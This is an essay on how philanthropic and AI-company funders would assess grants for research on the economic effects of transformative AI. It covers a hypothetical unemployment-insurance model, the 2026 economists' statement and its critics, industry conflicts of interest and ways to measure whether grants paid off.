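Suppose two economists ask for $400,000 over two years to model what would happen to American unemployment insurance if AI put millions of office workers out of work. They want to calculate when each state's insurance fund would run out and how long people would wait for their first payment.

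Sloan's reviewers would first ask whether the question is compelling and fits the foundation's priorities, which include emerging technologies. It probably does. The reviewers would then ask whether the methods can answer it convincingly. That is harder to show, because no state has experienced anything like the scenario being modelled. The economists could test their model on 2009 and 2020, when unemployment claims surged. If the model fitted those years, it could plausibly show what happens to a fund when claims rise fivefold, but not how many people AI will displace. The proposal would be stronger if the economists promised only to estimate the effect on the fund.

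Sloan also wants applicants to name people who are ready to help develop, test and use the answers. Two or three state labour departments could fill that role if they agreed beforehand to share their records. The economists would have to make the study easy to replicate, and they couldn't set out to prove that benefits should rise, because Sloan doesn't fund advocacy.

Coefficient Giving would worry less about the missing evidence. Deena Mousa, the programme officer who announced its call for proposals, writes that she doesn't expect applicants to resolve the uncertainty about which future is coming. But she is unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact. It would be weak to describe that path as "informing policymakers", and better to name, for example, an official who has to decide in 2027 whether to replace a state's old claims system, and explain who would suffer from a wrong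 decision.

Mousa also asks who benefits, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of mass displacement, in which case a new claims system would spare laid-off workers $200 million of hardship. Suppose also that the study makes the state 5 percentage points more likely to install the system in time. The study's expected benefit is then 0.10 × 0.05 × $200 million = $1 million, or 2.5 times its cost, not counting the cost of the new system.

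Applicants don't have to do this calculation, but Coefficient Giving's staff would need at least a rough probability to compare grants. The calculation also favours poorer countries because, with logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Coefficient Giving accepts work on rich countries, but the economists might do better to model a country where AI could take over call-centre work and the taxes on that work pay for clinics. Sloan would reject that version because it is concerned with the quality of life in the United States.

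The two funders differ most on how much to plan in advance. A Sloan reviewer needs a detailed description of the method to assess whether it will work. Mousa would rather get people working on important parts of the problem than fund projects specified in advance, because the scenarios are so uncertain. She might prefer to fund two years' salary for an economist who has never worked on AI than a polished research plan.

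Most of the other programmes would turn the proposal away.

| Programme | Size of a grant | Prospects of the $400,000 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Not fixed | Good, given its interest in scenarios |
| Anthropic's research fund | At least $1 million, mostly $5–30 million | Poor: too small, and not a trial |
| Coefficient Giving | Under $100,000 to over $1 million | Fair, if it could change a particular decision |
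| Sloan Foundation | Varies | Fair, with tested methods and named users |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $200,000 | Poor: no experiment |
| OpenAI's policy grants | About $71,000 in cash on average | Poor: too expensive |
| OpenAI's Research Exchange | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month | Poor: doesn't need OpenAI's data |

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to develop, evaluate or challenge an idea from the company's own policy paper, so researchers could disagree with OpenAI, but only on topics it had chosen.

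### "We Must Act Now"

Many economists want more research of this kind. On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a statement signed by more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatures. The signatories included Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, economists who seldom agree on politics, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, *We are driving in the fog*, 2026).

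The statement's three short paragraphs say that the signatories believe AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start work immediately, both on research into how such AI would affect the economy and on guardrails, incentives and institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people. They don't propose a budget or any particular policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad support to this vagueness.

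Most of the criticism was about the steering. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and said steering had destroyed nuclear power. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so redirecting that pursuit should come first.

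Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, refused to sign the open letter. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he doubts that AI will transform the economy by 2030 and asks why the letter mentions job losses before higher living standards. He objects most to building guardrails before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. His own version keeps the call for research but replaces the call for steering with a call to build the ability to respond quickly.

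One of McAfee's readers replied that institutions may be too slow to catch up with AI. Waiting for clear data carries the same danger in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed the statement, but in *AI's economic reckoning* he calls it too weak because it gives government no principle to follow.

McAfee and the signatories agree that the research should be done, which is what matters most to a funder of models. Their agreement is only modest evidence that the research is worth its cost, since people who study a subject usually think others should study it too. It also doesn't help a funder choose between two proposals.

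### Which economists to fund, if any

Joel Becker, in *Economists, mobilize*, is more specific. He works at METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, and describes the field as so short of people that economists could make important contributions quickly. He wants them to start with three questions:

- How soon could AI sharply speed up AI research?
- How soon after that would something like superintelligence follow?
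- What should governments do about it?

Becker adds that small studies of "yesterday's AI" are not a priority. By that standard, models of explosive growth would rank near the top, and many of the projects Schmidt Sciences funded in 2025, such as a study of AI in Kenyan pharmacies, would rank low. His ranking depends on his view that a dramatic acceleration could begin within a few years. If it doesn't, the pharmacy study may be the better use of money, and it could help patients either way. Becker still wants some experiments, including better trials of how much AI speeds up technical work, because that number is a necessary input to the growth models.

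Chris Leong, who works in AI safety, thinks the economics of transformative AI is an overrated field. He accepts that economists have some useful ways of thinking, but says their training inclines them to expect a future too close to normal and their record on advanced AI is poor. He would rather fund projects in which economics is one perspective among several. He would have been keener on building the field five years ago, but thinks it is now rather late because fields take years to build.

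The low growth forecasts that economists gave in Karger and colleagues' survey lend Leong some support. But if economists are picturing the wrong kind of AI, the best remedy may be to have them work alongside people who build it, which is roughly what Leong wants. His point about time counts against paying for new doctoral programmes, whose first graduates would arrive after 2030, but much less against a two-year grant to an experienced economist who changes subject.

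### When AI companies pay

Some of the leading economists in the field now work for the companies whose products they study. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Google and Anthropic have hired three top economics professors since May 2026. Anthropic also has a council of outside economists that includes Tyler Cowen, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Anthropic Economic Advisory Council Offers Expertise Regarding AI's Impact*.

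Close ties to industry aren't unusual in economics. ProMarket cites a study in which nearly 80 percent of academic financial economists had worked with industry in some capacity. Not all the ties are to AI developers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who disagree about the statement, co-founded a company that helps organisations understand how AI is changing them.

There are good reasons to accept the companies' help. They hold data that nobody else has and see new AI abilities before the public does. They can also give far more money, with pledges from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation together 15 to 45 times as large as Coefficient Giving's programme. And Anthropic has published results unfavourable to its industry, such as the high unemployment in its extreme scenario.

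Even alarming results can suit a company, though, because a scenario in which AI takes over 30 percent of the economy's work also serves as advertising for AI. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they made their economic proposals in June. Since a company gains from large forecasts when it wants investors and from reassuring ones when it fears regulation, readers can't correct for the bias by adjusting every number in the same direction.

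OpenAI has already faced an accusation of this kind. Tom Cunningham, who left its economic research team in September 2025 and now works at METR, described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired reported the message, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises it. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* records that four people told Wired OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings. The company replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. The four were anonymous, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

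The terms of the Research Exchange raise the same worry. Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but OpenAI reviews the work before publication for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Privacy is a good reason for a review, but "appropriate context" is vague enough that OpenAI could use it to ask researchers to soften a conclusion.

A company that reviews research before publication can mislead the public even if every published study is honest. Suppose 20 teams study whether AI reduces hiring, and ten find that it does. If the company holds back half of the unfavourable studies and none of the others, readers see five that find a reduction and ten that don't, instead of an even split. Nobody has shown that OpenAI does this, but outsiders couldn't tell if it did.

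If funders listed every study in a public register when it began, readers could ask what had happened to the missing five. Sloan already promotes a register for experiments. Contracts could also limit a company's review to confidential information and set a deadline for that review, after which the researchers could publish. For another OpenAI programme, *Teen development research grants* (2026) judges proposals partly by whether they can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI companies or not. The Exchange's published criteria include methodological rigour but not this test.

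Publishing a model's equations and code is probably the cheapest safeguard. It lets outsiders find mistakes like those in Jones's spending plan and in the proof by Aghion and colleagues, neither of which involved AI companies' money. But outsiders can't tell from the code whether the data are sound, and they still can't read the conversations from which Anthropic calculated its automation share.

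Outside reviewers help most when the company whose work they review doesn't choose them. Anthropic showed drafts of its scenarios to economists who disagreed with some of them, which is better than no review. But an independent funder could pay critics to look for flaws in the model and publish whatever they found. Yin and Ogut's tests of Anthropic's exposure measure are an example of such criticism.

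Mixed funding is another protection, as long as the funders have different interests. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, points out that OpenAI's grants went to organisations across the political spectrum. That guards against political bias, but the same AI company funded all 14 organisations. An economic model funded jointly by Sloan and Anthropic would be better protected, particularly if Sloan paid for the parts that need the most judgement.

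### How to tell whether a grant was worth it

Funders can easily check whether a team delivered what it promised. For example, OpenAI's grantees have six months to produce reports, prototypes and datasets. It is much harder to tell whether that work made anyone better off.

Researchers can occasionally test a model against real behaviour. *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes a project at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that received $100,000, half of it in credits. The team uses AI agents to simulate how households respond to government handouts, based on spending records from more than a million users of a South Korean budgeting app. South Korea gave out two rounds of cash in 2025, so the team can compare the simulated spending with what people bought.

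This is a better test than any transformative AI scenario has had, but it is fair only if the team excludes the spending that followed the handouts from the tool's training data. A good result would show that the tool can predict responses to a modest handout in a normal economy. Families might behave quite differently if a parent had lost a job to AI and didn't expect to find another.

A funder would judge most models by whether a decision changed. But governments act for many reasons, and officials may cite a study to support a choice they had already made. A funder could ask the officials beforehand what they intend to do and how sure they are, then ask again afterwards. Sloan's rule about naming users makes this possible by identifying the people to ask.

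A funder who judged research only by the decisions it changed would undervalue good work, even with a perfect record of those decisions. In the earlier example of a study worth paying for, the researchers raised no alarm in 85 percent of cases and the government did what it would have done anyway, so the funder would count most of these studies as failures.

Reuse is easier to count, but it is an imperfect measure of quality because people also reuse data when nothing better exists. Economists widely use the 2023 ratings of which tasks language models could speed up, so by this measure the money spent on them was very well spent. Acemoglu's and Arnon's papers would both add to the ratings' citation count, but that count wouldn't show which of the two interpreted the ratings correctly.

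Grants to measure an unknown parameter produce the clearest results. In the extreme scenario, for example, the average wage in 2030 varies by 27.5 percentage points depending on whether the elasticity of capital supply is 1 or 6. If a study ruled out values below 3, the range would shrink to 8.6 points, and wages would be above the no-AI path across that whole range. A funder could record the range before the study and compare it with the range afterwards.

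It would still be hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to one grant. Several teams may publish estimates at about the same time, and another funder might have paid for the work anyway. The new range could also be wrong if investors behave differently in a huge boom than they did in the years the study covers.

Coefficient Giving's approach suggests counting people who enter the field and stay in it. But funders pick applicants who are already interested, and many of them would have worked on AI without a grant. It is also unclear how to count a young economist who learns to model transformative AI on a philanthropic grant and then joins Anthropic. She would have better data and perhaps more influence there, but independent research would lose one of its few modellers.

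A lottery would be the cleanest way to separate a grant's effect from the recipient's talent. When a funder has more good proposals than money, it could fund the clear winners, draw lots among the borderline applicants, and five years later compare those who won the draw with those who lost. OpenAI had more than 400 applicants for its 14 grants, so finding a comparison group would have been easy, but 14 grants are far too few to show a difference. Several funders would have to pool their results. Five years is also a long wait for anyone who wants to know before 2030 which models to trust.
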